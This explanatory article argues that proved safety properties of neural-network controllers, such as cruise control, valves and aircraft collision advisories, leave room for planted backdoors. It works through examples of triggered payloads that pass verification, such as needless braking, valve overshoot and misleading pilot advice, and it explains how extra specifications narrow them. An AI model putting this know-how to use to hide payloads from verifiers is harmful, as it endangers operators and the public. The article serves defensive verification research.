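# Why verified safety properties of a learned controller do not rule out a backdoor

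## Learned controllers, safety proofs and backdoors

A learned controller is a neural network that runs a physical system. It takes in measurements from a pump, a vehicle or a generator and puts out the next command, such as how far to open a valve or how hard to brake. Engineers train the network on examples, or by trial and error in a simulator, until its commands are good enough. The result is a long list of numbers (the weights) that no one can read as a rule for turning measurements into commands. Researchers have therefore developed ways to prove things about the network, such as that a car under its control will keep a safe distance for the next five seconds, wherever it starts within a given range of positions.

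A backdoor is behaviour that somebody deliberately planted in a network and that appears only under a condition they chose. The rest of the time, the controller works normally. A controller with a correct safety proof can still have a backdoor, because the proof covers only the safety properties that were verified.

### The closed loop

Control engineers call the physical system the plant, and they describe it at any moment by a list of numbers called the state, written x. The plant changes according to a law

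x' = f(x, u),

where x' is the rate at which the state is changing and u is the command. The network supplies u. Plant and network running together, each acting on the other, make up the closed loop.

Once every sampling period, the network reads its inputs and computes a command, which it holds until the next period while the plant keeps moving. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) compares tools that verify loops of this form. One of its test problems is a car that follows another car. The state consists of the position, speed and acceleration of each car. Every 0.1 seconds, a small network receives the gap, the following car's speed, the difference in speed and two fixed settings, and returns an acceleration. The property to prove is that for 5 seconds after the car in front starts braking, the gap never falls below 10 plus 1.4 times the following car's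 speed, which comes to 52 at the starting speed of about 30.

The proof has to hold for every starting state in a box called the initial set, with the gap anywhere from 79 to 100, the front car's speed from 32 to 32.2, and so on. The 5 seconds are the horizon. Once the statement about the gap is proved for the whole initial set, it is a verified property. All four tools in the comparison proved it in under four seconds.

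The result can even depend on whether a tool models the hold between ticks. One of the four tools, immrax, does not, and treats the network as reacting continuously. On an inverted pendulum problem, the other three tools proved that the controller meets its specification, while immrax, with the same network and specification, found a run that breaks it. The three proofs apply to a model of the loop that differs from immrax's.

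### Reachable sets, Lyapunov functions and invariant sets

The car example needs a reachability proof. The reachable set contains every state the loop can enter from the initial set within the horizon, and if it contains no unsafe state, the loop is safe for that long. Nobody can compute this set exactly for general nonlinear plants, so the tools compute a somewhat larger set that is certain to contain it. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) describes the procedure, which goes one sampling period at a time. The tool starts with the set of states the plant might be in and encloses all the commands the network could give for those states. It then encloses all the states the plant could pass through while it holds those commands, and uses the result as the starting point for the next period. At the end, it checks whether the enclosures contain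 any unsafe states.

A reachability proof of this kind stops at its horizon. To prove that a plant settles at a target and stays there, engineers use a Lyapunov function, which measures how far the plant is from where it should be, rather as height measures how far a marble is from the bottom of a bowl. Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train a controller and such a function V together. They work in discrete steps, so f here gives the next state directly. With the target at x = 0 and the controller written π, the conditions are:

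- V(0) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 for every other x;
- V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) < 0 for every other x, so that V falls at each step.

The last condition covers infinitely many states, so the check divides a region X of the state space into boxes and computes an upper bound on the change in V over each box. If the bound is below zero, the condition holds at every state in that box.

That is still not enough, because the plant might leave X in a single step and land in a state where nothing has been checked. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore find the smallest value of V, c\*, in the shell of states around X that the plant could land in. They then keep only the starting states where V is below some c smaller than c\*. V falls from any of these states, so the next state also has V below c. That state cannot lie in the shell, where V is at least c\*, so it is still in X. The same argument applies to every later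 step, so the plant never leaves X and V keeps falling.

The check omits only a small neighbourhood of the target, where the decrease in V shrinks towards zero and becomes hard to confirm numerically. Under some further conditions the plant provably ends up near the target, but the proof does not establish that it converges to the exact point.

The set of states with V below c is an example of an invariant set, which the loop never leaves once it has entered. Engineers can also look for such a set directly, without using distance from a target. They look for a set that contains no forbidden state and show that the next state from any state in the set is also in the set. A loop that starts in the set then stays safe indefinitely, as long as the model of the loop remains accurate. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues,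 2026) includes nine control tasks of this type, in which the tools must check both conditions over an entire bounded state space.

### Why a verifier may answer "unknown"

An over-approximation is an enclosure deliberately made larger than the true set it contains. If everything in the enclosure meets the specification, then so does the true set, as *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) explains for a network's outputs. But if part of the enclosure is unsafe, the true set may still be safe, because the unsafe part may lie outside it.

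*FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network outputs, defines a verifier as sound if whatever it certifies holds, and complete if it can certify everything that holds. A method that relies on loose enclosures can be sound without being complete. Some tools are both sound and complete for certain networks because they split the problem into ever smaller pieces. PyRAT, a verifier that Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, always reaches a true-or-false answer on one common class of network if given enough time, but the time needed is a practical limit.

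So a verifier has three possible results: a proof, a counterexample, or "unknown". The two-link pendulum in the comparison by Sasaki and colleagues produced all of them. For one controller, the tool CORA gave up after about six seconds with "unknown". CROWN-Reach proved the same property in 67 seconds by cutting the initial set into 225 pieces and enclosing each separately. The controller had been fine all along, and CORA's enclosure had been too loose to show it. For a second controller, which had to stay within tighter limits, CROWN-Reach simulated a run from one corner of the initial set and watched it leave the permitted region. One bad run settles the matter. (The second controller was the one labelled "more robust".)

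"Unknown" is therefore an acceptable answer in the competition. Ladner and colleagues award 10 points for a correct result, none for "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong one. The dangerous mistake is to answer "holds" when the property fails. One entrant, SobolBox, tests a network at many sample points, searches outward from the most extreme results, and treats the range of outputs it has found as the full range. The true range may be wider, because the search can miss outputs. SobolBox's developer describes its "holds" answers as high-confidence but unsound. To catch such mistakes, the competition includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples that standard search methods tend to miss. A backdoor is much like one of these counterexamples, provided the property forbids what the backdoor does.

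A verifier can also have bugs even when its method is sound. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) ran eight software verifiers on 912 problems involving neural networks. Most of the results were inconclusive and about 3% were wrong. The paper lists ten of the wrong results as "safe" verdicts, all from a single tool.

### Backdoors, triggers and payloads

A backdoor's trigger is the condition that activates it, and its payload is what the controller then does. Many authors call the whole arrangement a "trojan". *BehaviorGuard* (2026), a paper on defending controllers trained by trial and error, defines a backdoor by comparing two controllers. Let π be an honestly trained controller, π_b the backdoored one, and δ(x) the input x with the trigger added. Then π_b(x) is close to π(x) on ordinary inputs, while π_b(δ(x)) is close to the output the attacker wants.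 The trigger may be a change to a single reading, a pattern spread over several time steps, or a particular behavior by another machine in the environment.

In *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026) demonstrated a backdoor on a real wheeled robot that had to cross an intersection without hitting another vehicle. The robot crossed safely unless the trigger was present, in which case it accelerated and crashed. In their formal set-up, the triggered states lie outside the set of ordinary states, so the robot would not otherwise receive the trigger as an input.

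A backdoor's trigger can be an ordinary operating state. Younesi, Lucia and Youssef (2026), in *Trojan Attacks on Neural Network Controllers for Robotic Systems*, simulated a shop robot with a backdoor that was triggered when the robot was inside a 20-centimetre square near its charging station. The payload either stopped the robot short of the charger or made it speed up. The backdoor was meant to leave the wheel commands unchanged everywhere else. In this scenario, the attacker has no access to the robot's sensors after deployment but doesn't need it, because the robot drives itself to the trigger whenever its battery runs low.

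An ordinary training fault can look like a backdoor from outside, since a network may behave badly in part of the state space because it had little training data there. But an attacker chooses the condition that triggers a backdoor and can wait for it or bring it about, so estimates of how often the controller would meet that condition by chance are a poor guide to the risk. The difference may not be visible in the network. In its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, cites a result that backdoors are indistinguishable from naturally occurring features in the data unless one assumes something more about the attack. This does not affect verification, which checks what the network computes, regardless of how it came to compute it.

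An adversarial example is a small change to the input that makes an honestly trained network fail by exploiting a weakness it already has. In a backdoor attack, the attacker first changes the network, then relies on a trigger to exploit that change later. NIST describes backdoor attacks as the only ones that require control over both the training data and the inputs at the time of use, though the shop robot example suggests that this is too strict for controllers.

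A backdoor can get into a controller by several routes:

- An attacker who can add or alter training examples can teach the network to associate the trigger with the payload, which NIST calls backdoor poisoning.
- The maker of a simulator can do it through the simulator's responses, without seeing or touching the rewards used in training, as Rathbun and colleagues showed.
- Someone with access to the finished network can change its weights directly, the attack that *Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) studies.
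- A compromised supplier or a tampered software update can add the hidden part after training, as in the scenario of Younesi and colleagues.

### The operator who did not train the controller

Backdoors would matter little to an organisation that trained its own controller on its own data and guarded the result, but many organisations will not do this. *PNAct* (2025), a study of backdoors in controllers trained under safety constraints, assumes that a user hands the training to another party or downloads a finished network before using it. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), official guidance that the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with partners in several countries, covers the computers that run physical processes such as dams and water treatment. It lists buying a ready-made AI system from a vendor as one way to obtain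 it, and notes that some industrial controllers already run small pre-trained models. It also warns that attackers can manipulate data, models and deployment software to get around safety measures.

CISA advises such operators to make vendors explain how AI is built into their products and where the models come from. This is sensible, but the operator still has to trust what the vendor and its suppliers say. Testing can miss a backdoor, since a competent attacker designs it to stay inactive during tests. Inspecting the weights may not help either, because cryptographers have constructed backdoors that no efficient test can detect.

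A proof looks much better than any of these. Operators can rerun the verifier on the network they received, using their own model of the plant, without trusting anyone's account of the training. A proof also covers every state in a specified set, including any rare ones an attacker might have chosen, whereas testing covers only a sample. If the verifier is sound, its code has no bugs, and the proof is correct, what have the operators learned about hidden behaviour?

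## What a verified property leaves a controller free to do

They have learned whatever the proved statement implies. A typical safety property, written out in full, has this form:

for every starting state x(0) in X₀, every disturbance w in W, and every time t from 0 to T, the state x(t) is in S.

X₀ is the initial set and T is the horizon. S is the safe set, the states the specification allows. In the car-following problem, S contained the states in which the gap was long enough for the following car's speed. A disturbance is anything other than the controller that acts on the plant, such as wind, and W is the range of disturbances the proof covers.

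The controller affects whether this statement holds only through x(t). Two networks that keep the plant in S both satisfy it, even if they send very different commands. A single network that behaves one way on most days and very differently on others also satisfies it, as long as it always keeps the plant in S.

Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, describe such properties using traces, the sequences of states in individual runs. A trace property P is a set of acceptable traces, and a system satisfies P if every trace it can produce belongs to P. Each run therefore passes or fails on its own, so the traces of a run with the trigger and a run without it can both belong to P, however different they are.

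### What a proof does exclude

A proof of this kind still rules out many backdoors. If a backdoor's trigger can occur within the covered states and disturbances, and its payload would push the plant out of S, then the property is false and a sound verifier cannot accept it.

The verifier's enclosure contains every command the network can output for inputs in the covered set. This includes the backdoor's payload if any of those inputs activates the neurons that produce it. The verifier does not search for triggers, so this holds however well the attacker hid the backdoor.

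Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, found an unintended version of this. They trained a network to steer a simulated Zeppelin around obstacles in gusty wind. After 1.4 million training steps, it flew for 30,000 test steps without a crash. The verifier still found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space, though the researchers had expected it to confirm that the network was safe or nearly so. The danger arose only after particular sequences of gusts, which almost never came up in the tests because the simulator drew the wind at random. Nobody planted this behaviour, but an attacker who wanted the Zeppelin to crash in a rare wind would have produced much the same thing, and the same check would have caught it.

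They also checked a set of networks that advise pilots on how to avoid another aircraft. The previous advice determines which network is used. Two of the eight networks passed with the other aircraft in level flight. For each of the other six, the verifier listed every region of inputs with unsafe advice, about 5,000 to 49,000 regions per network. In one case, a pilot who has been told to climb is told to descend instead, and the two aircraft nearly collide six seconds later.

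Whether verification catches a backdoor depends on the payload. The backdoored shop robot of Younesi and colleagues could speed up near its charger or stop short of it. If S includes a speed limit and the proof covers the area around the charger, a robot that breaks the limit there will fail verification. A robot that stops short of the charger can pass, because a stationary robot is still in S.

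### Permitted commands

Many specifications restrict the controller's commands directly. For each state x, a safety envelope gives a set C(x) of permitted commands, and the controller may send any of them. *Automatic Generation of Communication Requirements for Enforcing Multi-Agent Safety* (2018) explains why designers leave this choice open. The surest way to stop two vehicles colliding is to hold both at zero speed, but then neither gets anywhere. A controller usually has goals besides safety and needs some freedom to pursue them.

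It is not enough for C(x) to contain the commands that keep the plant in S for the next moment. A car one metre behind a parked lorry at motorway speed has not crashed yet, but no amount of braking will save it. As *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out, when commands have limits, S may contain states from which every possible command eventually leads to a violation. Engineers therefore look for a smaller set I inside S, chosen so that from every state in I at least one command keeps the plant in I. C(x) then contains the commands that do this. If f gives the next state, the requirement is:

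if x is in I, u is in C(x) and w is in W, then f(x, u, w) is in I.

*Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019) gives a version for plants that move continuously. It describes the safe set by a function h that is positive inside the set and zero on its boundary. A command is permitted if it keeps the rate of change of h at or above −α(h(x)), where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. So h may fall quickly when the plant is deep inside the safe set, must fall more slowly near the boundary, and may not fall at all on the boundary. Ames and colleagues prove that any controller that always chooses permitted commands keeps the plant safe, as long as its commands do not jump when the state changes slightly.

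The word "any" is what makes such theorems useful to engineers. It also covers controllers with backdoors.

### Switching between two compliant controllers

Let π₁ be a controller that does its job well and π₂ one that does something its owner would hate. Suppose that both choose from C(x) for every x in I. Let a third controller, π_b, send π₁(x) normally and π₂(x) whenever a trigger of any kind is present.

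π_b keeps the plant safe for as long as it runs. The proof takes four steps:

1. The plant starts at a state in I.
2. At any state x in I, π_b sends either π₁(x) or π₂(x). Both are in C(x), so its command is in C(x).
3. By the requirement on C(x), the next state is also in I, whatever the disturbance.
4. The same reasoning applies at the next state, and so on indefinitely. Since I lies inside S, the plant never leaves S.

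The proof uses no facts about the trigger, so it holds whether the trigger comes on once in ten years or flips at every step. It also holds for any number of payloads. A better verifier would not help, because π_b does have the property.

The room for a payload depends on the size of C(x). If the envelope permitted exactly one command in each state, π₁ and π₂ would have to be the same controller, but a network would then have nothing left to learn.

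The four steps above never assumed that commands vary smoothly, so in a loop that computes a command once per period and holds it, they still apply when π_b jumps from one command to another as the trigger appears. The theorem of Ames and colleagues excludes such jumps, but a backdoored network can avoid them. The output of the usual kinds of network changes continuously with the input, so the network can pass through a narrow band of inputs in which it sends a mixture of the two commands. The mixture is also permitted if C(x) is convex, meaning that it contains everything between any two of its members. The sets that Ames and colleagues use are convex whenever the range of commands the actuator can carry out is convex, because their condition is linear in u.

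The argument carries over to stability if both controllers satisfy the Lyapunov condition with the same function V. For every x other than the target, suppose that

V(f(x, π₁(x))) < V(x) and V(f(x, π₂(x))) < V(x).

The controller π_b always takes one of these two steps, so V falls either way. Let D(x) be the smaller of the two drops, which does not depend on the trigger. V then falls by at least D(x) at every step. If f, V and both controllers are continuous, D(x) can approach zero only near the target, so V cannot level off anywhere else and the plant converges to the target. Liberzon (2023), in *Commutation relations and stability of switched systems*, calls such a V a common Lyapunov function and gives the corresponding continuous-time result, that the plant is stable under any switching between the controllers.

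Tsai, Zahed and colleagues (2026) apply this result in *Forward-Invariant Policy Classes for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Multicopter Control*. They design a small library of controllers for a hovering quadcopter, all with the same V, and train a network to choose among them as conditions change. The guarantee holds for every possible sequence of choices, including the random ones the network tries during training, so the system needs no separate safety filter. By the same theorem, the guarantee would still hold if somebody had planted a backdoor in the network. Tsai and colleagues state that the guarantee covers fourteen bounds on how far the quadcopter may stray from its planned motion, under a simplified model, and does not imply any physical constraint outside those bounds.

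Verification benchmarks use the same kind of condition. In one that Ladner and colleagues describe, tools must certify the Lyapunov stability of a quadrotor controller on randomly chosen rings of states, where V lies between two given values. Any command that lowers V satisfies the condition, whatever else it does.

### A valve with two behaviours

Let x be the distance of a valve from its target position, in millimetres, and let u be how far a motor moves it in one step. The plant is

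x⁺ = x + u,

where x⁺ is the next state. Suppose that a verifier has proved the condition

|x + u| ≤ 0.9|x|

for every state. The distance from the target then shrinks by at least 10% per step. This is a Lyapunov condition with V(x) = |x|, and it proves that the valve settles at its target. For positive x, it permits any command from −1.9x to −0.1x.

Normally, the controller sends u = −0.5x, which halves the distance each time. When triggered, it sends u = −1.9x. The valve then overshoots and ends up on the other side of the target, at −0.9x, which is only just close enough to comply. The first steps from x = 5 are:

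| Step | Normal: position | Normal: command | Triggered: position | Triggered: command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −2.5 | 5 | −9.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | −1.25 | −4.5 | +8.55 |
| 3 | 1.25 | −0.625 | 4.05 | −7.695 |
| 4 | 0.625 | −0.3125 | −3.645 | +6.9255 |

In normal operation, the motor's movements add up to 2.5 + 1.25 + 0.625 + … = 5 millimetres, the shortest possible route to the target. The triggered movements are 9.5, 8.55, 7.695 and so on, each 0.9 times the one before, and they add up to 9.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 95 millimetres. The motor travels nineteen times as far to reach the same place. It also takes 44 steps, rather than the normal 7, to bring its distance from the target below 1% of the starting distance.

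The trigger can come at any point. If it arrives after two normal steps, the valve is at 1.25 and the motor moves it a further 19 × 1.25 = 23.75 millimetres in total. All these runs satisfy the same condition, so one certificate covers them. The condition has no term for how far the motor travels, but a factor smaller than 0.9 would restrict such a payload more.

### Properties that switching can break

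The switching argument requires the second controller to be safe from every state where it might take over. A reachability proof for that controller may not establish this. For example, two controllers might steer a car past an obstacle, one to the left and one to the right, each with a correct proof for the same initial set. Each proof covers only the states that its own controller reaches from that set. If a trigger replaces the left-hand controller with the right-hand one when the car is alongside the obstacle, the car is in a state that the right-hand proof does not cover, and it may steer straight into the obstacle.

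Both proofs are correct, but the combined network crashes. A sound verifier that analyses the combined network will not certify it, as long as the covered set includes the trigger, which gives the operator some reassurance. To pass this check, the attacker has to find a payload that is safe from wherever the trigger can occur.

For safety properties, though, such payloads are not hard to characterise. *Compositional synthesis of almost maximally permissible safety controllers* (2021) restates the result that a given plant and safe set have a largest safe envelope, C\*, which contains the permitted commands of every other safe envelope. *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints* (2015) has a similar result for games between a controller and its environment: if the goal is to stay safe, a single most permissive strategy includes all the winning ones. Controllers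 that always choose from C\* can take over from one another at any moment. The two steering controllers failed because the right-hand one, in a state it was never designed for, chose a command outside C\*.

The exception is more fundamental for properties which require that something good eventually happens, such as a robot reaching its target. Clarkson and Schneider call these liveness properties, as opposed to safety properties, which require that something bad never happens. *Hybrid Feedback for Autonomous Navigation in Environments with Arbitrary Convex Obstacles* (2021) considers a robot that heads straight for its target and goes round any obstacle in its way, either clockwise or counter-clockwise. If it chose the direction arbitrarily each time, some arrangements of obstacles could trap it in an endless loop around the target. To avoid this, the controller bases its choice on the robot's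 position relative to the line from its start to its target.

Obstacles with hollows make this harder, because the robot may stop and restart its detour several times around the same one. *Hybrid Feedback Control Design for Non-Convex Obstacle Avoidance* (2023) keeps the robot going in one direction throughout, since otherwise it might retrace its own path. Either direction works if the robot sticks to it. A trigger that keeps changing the direction could prevent the robot from ever reaching its goal, even though it never hits anything.

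An envelope is checked one state at a time, so it is a poor fit for goals such as returning to a goal state again and again. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (2026) studies games with this kind of goal. The paper constructs a template of permitted moves, then gives examples of winning strategies that do not follow it.

The two controllers had to share the same V because alternating between controllers can be unstable even when each is stable alone. Suppose the state is a pair of numbers (a, b), and one controller always takes the plant from (a, b) to (2b, 0), while the other takes it from (a, b) to (0, 2a). Used alone, each reaches the target (0, 0) in two steps. But if they alternate, starting with the first one at (0, 1), the plant goes to (2, 0), then (0, 4), then (8, 0), doubling its distance from the target at every step. Each controller has its own Lyapunov function. V = |a|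 + 3|b| works for the first, but the second can make this V rise.

An operator would miss this by checking only the normal behaviour, or by checking the two behaviours separately with different functions. Checking the whole network with one V avoids the problem. If V falls for every value of every input, including the one that carries the trigger, then V is a common function for all the behaviours that input can select. *On Path-Complete Lyapunov Functions* (2017) notes that, for linear plants in discrete time, a common function always exists if the plant is stable under arbitrary switching. However, no algorithm can decide in every case whether a plant is stable in this sense.

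### How VerSAILLE proves safety for unlimited time

Teuber and colleagues developed a method called VerSAILLE for taking an envelope from control theory and proving that a network stays within it. They write the envelope in differential dynamic logic, a formal language for systems that combine software with continuous motion. Their statements have the form

initial conditions → [(controller; plant)\*] safe.

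The star means any number of repetitions, and the square brackets mean that what follows is true after every possible run. The whole formula means that if the initial conditions hold, the plant is safe however many times the controller acts and the plant responds.

Their running example is another car that follows a car in front. The envelope gives the controller three options. It may brake as hard as possible in any state. It may hold its speed relative to the front car if there is enough room, and it may choose any acceleration within the car's limits if a stricter test of the distance and speeds is met. The method has four stages:

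1. Somebody proves that the envelope is safe, using a proof assistant called KeYmaera X. The proof rests on an invariant, a condition that is true at the start and stays true after each round. For the car, the invariant is that the gap is positive and at least v²/(2B), where v is the relative speed and B the maximum braking. This is the distance the car needs for an emergency stop.
2. A tool called ModelPlex turns the envelope into a formula that determines, for any state, whether a given command is permitted.
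3. A verifier searches for a state that satisfies the invariant but for which the network's command breaks the formula.
4. If the verifier proves that there is no such state, the guarantee for the envelope carries over to the network.

The third stage examines only the network. It does not need to follow the car's motion because the first stage has already accounted for it, so the result has no time limit. The proof that the guarantee carries over is an induction much like the four-step argument above. The envelope permits each command the network issues, so the invariant remains true after each round.

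Engineers can compute the envelope automatically. *CESAR* (2023) takes a list of possible actions and a model of the plant, and computes the invariant and the conditions under which each action is safe. It also makes sure that at least one safe action is always available.

The formulas from stage two are hard for ordinary verifiers, which accept only linear constraints and a simple logical structure. Teuber and colleagues split the inputs into regions, replace each nonlinear constraint with linear approximations, and run an ordinary verifier on each region. They then check any counterexample against the original constraints, since it may be an artefact of the approximation. Splitting the inputs greatly reduces the number of queries. For one of the aircraft networks, their method produced about 19,000, while a naive rewriting could have produced up to 39 trillion.

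They tried the method on a car-following network with four layers of 64 neurons. About 3% of its inputs led to unsafe commands, and simulated cars crashed as a result. They trained it further, starting some of the runs in the unsafe regions, until it was safe everywhere except at very small distances, where an emergency brake could take over. The verifier needed 124 seconds to prove this for trips of any length. Only one of the four closed-loop tools they compared it with proved anything on this problem, and that tool took 711 seconds to show that the car was safe for a tenth of a second, starting from 0.009% of the states.

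In Clarkson and Schneider's terms, the network refines the envelope, since the envelope permits everything the network does. Refinement preserves every trace property, so the network is as safe as the envelope. But a refinement can still behave in ways nobody intended. Clarkson and Schneider give the example of a program that may output 0, 1 or a secret bit. A version that always outputs the secret bit is a valid refinement, and it reveals the secret every time.

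The car's envelope always permits full braking. A network could therefore follow the front car smoothly, brake as hard as possible at one combination of distance and relative speed, and still pass verification. The proof would be correct, because the car never hits the one in front and the model does not include a car behind it.

The verification of the aircraft networks leaves more behavior unchecked. Teuber and colleagues, like earlier researchers, left out the advice "clear of conflict", which means that the pilot need not do anything. The two networks that passed are safe when they give other advice, but a backdoor that made them advise "clear of conflict" as another aircraft approached would not have affected the result.

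## Harm that stays within the verified limits

Needless emergency braking also satisfies the specification of the car-following problem, a cruise-control benchmark in the competition that Sasaki and colleagues report. The required gap is 10 + 1.4v, where v is the following car's speed. At the start, the required gap is 52 and the actual gap is between 79 and 100, so the car has about 27 to 48 to spare.

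Call this spare distance M:

M = gap − 10 − 1.4v.

If a is the following car's acceleration, M changes at the rate

M' = (speed of the front car − v) − 1.4a.

Under braking, a is negative, which raises M at once. Braking also lowers v, so from then on the gap is wider and the required gap is smaller. If one network satisfies the property, so does any network that brakes at least as hard at every moment. A trigger could therefore switch on harder braking at any point in the 5 seconds without violating the property.

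The competition's equations let us calculate how much room there is. The table starts from the smallest gap, 79, with the following car travelling at 30 and the front car travelling at 32 and braking at 2. Each row gives the outcome after 5 seconds if the following car's network sends a constant acceleration command. The calculation leaves out air drag, which is tiny here.

| Command | Own speed | Gap | Required gap |
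|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 3 | 130 | 14.2 |
| −2 | 21 | 89 | 39.4 |
| 0 | 30 | 68.5 | 52 |
| +0.5 | 32.25 | 63.4 | 55.2 |

All four runs satisfy the property throughout. In the first run, the car has nearly stopped while the car in front is still travelling at 23. In the last run, it has spent 5 seconds accelerating towards a braking car. If both cars carried on like this, they would collide about 4 seconds after the end of the horizon.

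Sasaki and colleagues describe the network as respecting limits on speed, acceleration and distance, but the property that the tools prove covers only distance.

### The car behind

Suppose a third car, which the model leaves out, is following 40 metres behind the network's car, and both are travelling at 30 metres per second. The network brakes its car to a stop. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes equally hard. That driver needs 45 metres more road than the car ahead but has only 40, so the two cars collide even though the verified property still holds.

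Braking of this kind causes crashes without any attacker. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26V316* (2026), which Hyundai filed with the US road-safety regulator, covers 421,078 vehicles whose collision-avoidance software could brake suddenly and earlier than the driver expected. Hyundai had received 376 reports. Four described crashes in which a closely following vehicle hit the Hyundai from behind, allegedly injuring four people. Hyundai attributed the braking to camera software that was "conservatively tuned" to detect impending frontal crashes. Its US safety office began investigating in January 2025 and did not reproduce the braking until that June, although nobody had tried to hide the fault.

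There are other such cases. NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2025) lists 106 reports for an investigation into "Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking".

### Needless and reversed advice to pilots

The competition's aircraft problem comes from Julian and Kochenderfer's *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019). They built VerticalCAS, an open-source system inspired by early versions of ACAS X, a real family of collision-avoidance systems. Once a second, it gives the pilot one of nine advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more". Researchers still use the design as a test case, most recently in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026).

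Julian and Kochenderfer computed a large table that scores every advisory in every situation. The scoring penalises near collisions, unnecessary alerts, reversals of direction, changes in the strength of the advice, and advice that takes the aircraft through the other's altitude. They then trained nine small networks to reproduce the table. The property they proved rules out only near mid-air collisions, in which the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

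The networks gave the same advice as the table 94.9% of the time. The proof succeeded despite the disagreements, with at least 390 feet of vertical separation at the moment when the aircraft could meet. These disagreements were ordinary approximation errors, but the proof would also succeed with disagreements that an attacker had chosen, provided they kept the aircraft apart.

The competition's version covers less. The aircraft starts about 130 feet above the other one and is descending, 25 seconds before they could meet. It must stay more than 100 feet above or below the other aircraft at each of the next ten one-second steps. The tools proved this for the slowest initial descent, 19.5 feet per second, and found violations for the two fastest. At 22.5 feet per second, the property held if the pilot always chose the middle of the permitted accelerations but failed if the pilot always chose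 the worst. The specification doesn't limit how many advisories the network issues or how often it reverses them, so a backdoored network could send the pilot on a pointless climb away from the other aircraft and still satisfy the specification.

Reversals can be dangerous, however, as Julian and Kochenderfer found when they changed their model of the pilot. Their main proof assumes that the pilot follows each advisory immediately. When they allowed for a delay of up to three seconds, many near collisions became reachable. For example, the network might advise a descent because the other aircraft was just above. The pilot, still following older advice, would climb past it, and the network would then switch to advising a climb. Adding a rule that blocked any second reversal made the system provably safe again. The networks had already been prone to these reversals under the first model, but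 there the reversals caused no harm that the property covered.

Retraining a controller to satisfy a proved property more robustly can worsen a property the proof leaves out. Julian and Kochenderfer also built HorizontalCAS, which advises pilots to turn left or right. It was safe only if both aircraft followed the assumed turn rates almost exactly. To get a more robust proof, they lowered the penalty for alerts and retrained the networks. The new networks kept the aircraft further apart but alerted more often.

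The proof also covers only the advisory with the highest score. ACAS X uses the full set of scores to choose an action when several aircraft are nearby. In a system that did the same, a network could distort the lower scores without affecting a proof about two aircraft.

### What specifications leave out

These harms escape the specifications for different reasons, which matter because each needs a different repair.

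Many quantities do not appear in the property. In another competition problem, the controller is supposed to use a rotating weight to bring a cart on a spring to rest. The property, which three tools proved, requires the cart's position and speed, and the weight's angle and rate of turn, to stay between −2 and 2 for 20 seconds. But the surface is frictionless, so a controller that held the weight still would satisfy the property while leaving the cart swinging about one unit each way for the whole 20 seconds.

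A controller that provably keeps a pumping station's tank between two levels could still start and stop the pumps far more often than necessary, which wears out the motors and wastes electricity. A generator could stay within its speed and temperature limits while producing less power than its owner has promised to deliver. A treatment plant could keep every level and pressure in range and still produce worse water if the specification doesn't cover water quality.

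Sometimes the model leaves out a person or a machine. The cruise-control model omits the car behind, and VerticalCAS omits any third aircraft. A specification for a dam might keep the reservoir between two levels without any model of the river below, where sudden changes in flow could affect people. The designer would have to add the river to the plant model, because tighter limits on the reservoir would not help.

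Limits may also apply in only one direction. The cruise-control property sets a minimum gap but no maximum. In the competition's spacecraft problem, the craft is supposed to dock with another, and the property caps its speed at

0.2 + 0.002054 × distance.

If a craft's verified speed limit rises with its distance from the target, the craft can stay within the limit without ever approaching the target, and it can fly away faster the further it gets. Likewise, a cooling system proved to stay below a maximum temperature can still run at full power when nothing needs cooling.

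Limiting a quantity from both above and below leaves less room for harm, but only in that quantity. The competition's quadrotor must reach an altitude between 0.94 and 1.06 and stay there until the 5 seconds are over. Its horizontal position is unrestricted, so it can drift sideways.

Finally, harm can build up slowly and occur after the verified horizon, like the collision in the last row of the table. Suppose a proof covers one day at a reservoir, starting from any water level in a stated range. The controller may leave the level slightly lower than it should be at the end of each day. After some weeks, the reservoir starts the day below the range, and the proof no longer applies. Proving that the water level stays within an invariant set, with no time limit, rules out this drift, but it does not rule out metal fatigue or worn bearings unless the state includes them.

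### Adding the missing property

An engineer will reply that these examples only show bad specifications, and that if needless motor movement is a problem, the specification should limit it.

This works, and the valve from the previous section shows how. Its controller had to bring the valve at least 10% closer to the target at every step, which still let a backdoor make the motor travel 95 millimetres instead of 5. Add a counter z to the state, starting at zero, that records the total distance travelled:

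z⁺ = z + |u|.

The specification can then require that z never exceeds 1.2 times the valve's starting distance from the target. If the valve starts 5 millimetres away, the limit is 6 millimetres. Normal operation uses 5 millimetres, but the first triggered movement alone is 9.5 millimetres. A sound verifier will therefore reject the backdoored controller, provided the proof covers the trigger.

But the attacker can choose a different payload, one that makes the triggered controller move the valve by only a tenth of the remaining distance at each step. The motor then travels no more than 5 millimetres in total and the original condition still holds, but the valve settles as slowly as with the first payload. On a valve that has to close quickly, that delay could matter more than the wear. The designer can rule out this payload too by adding a time limit, but then has to anticipate other payloads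 that satisfy all three conditions.

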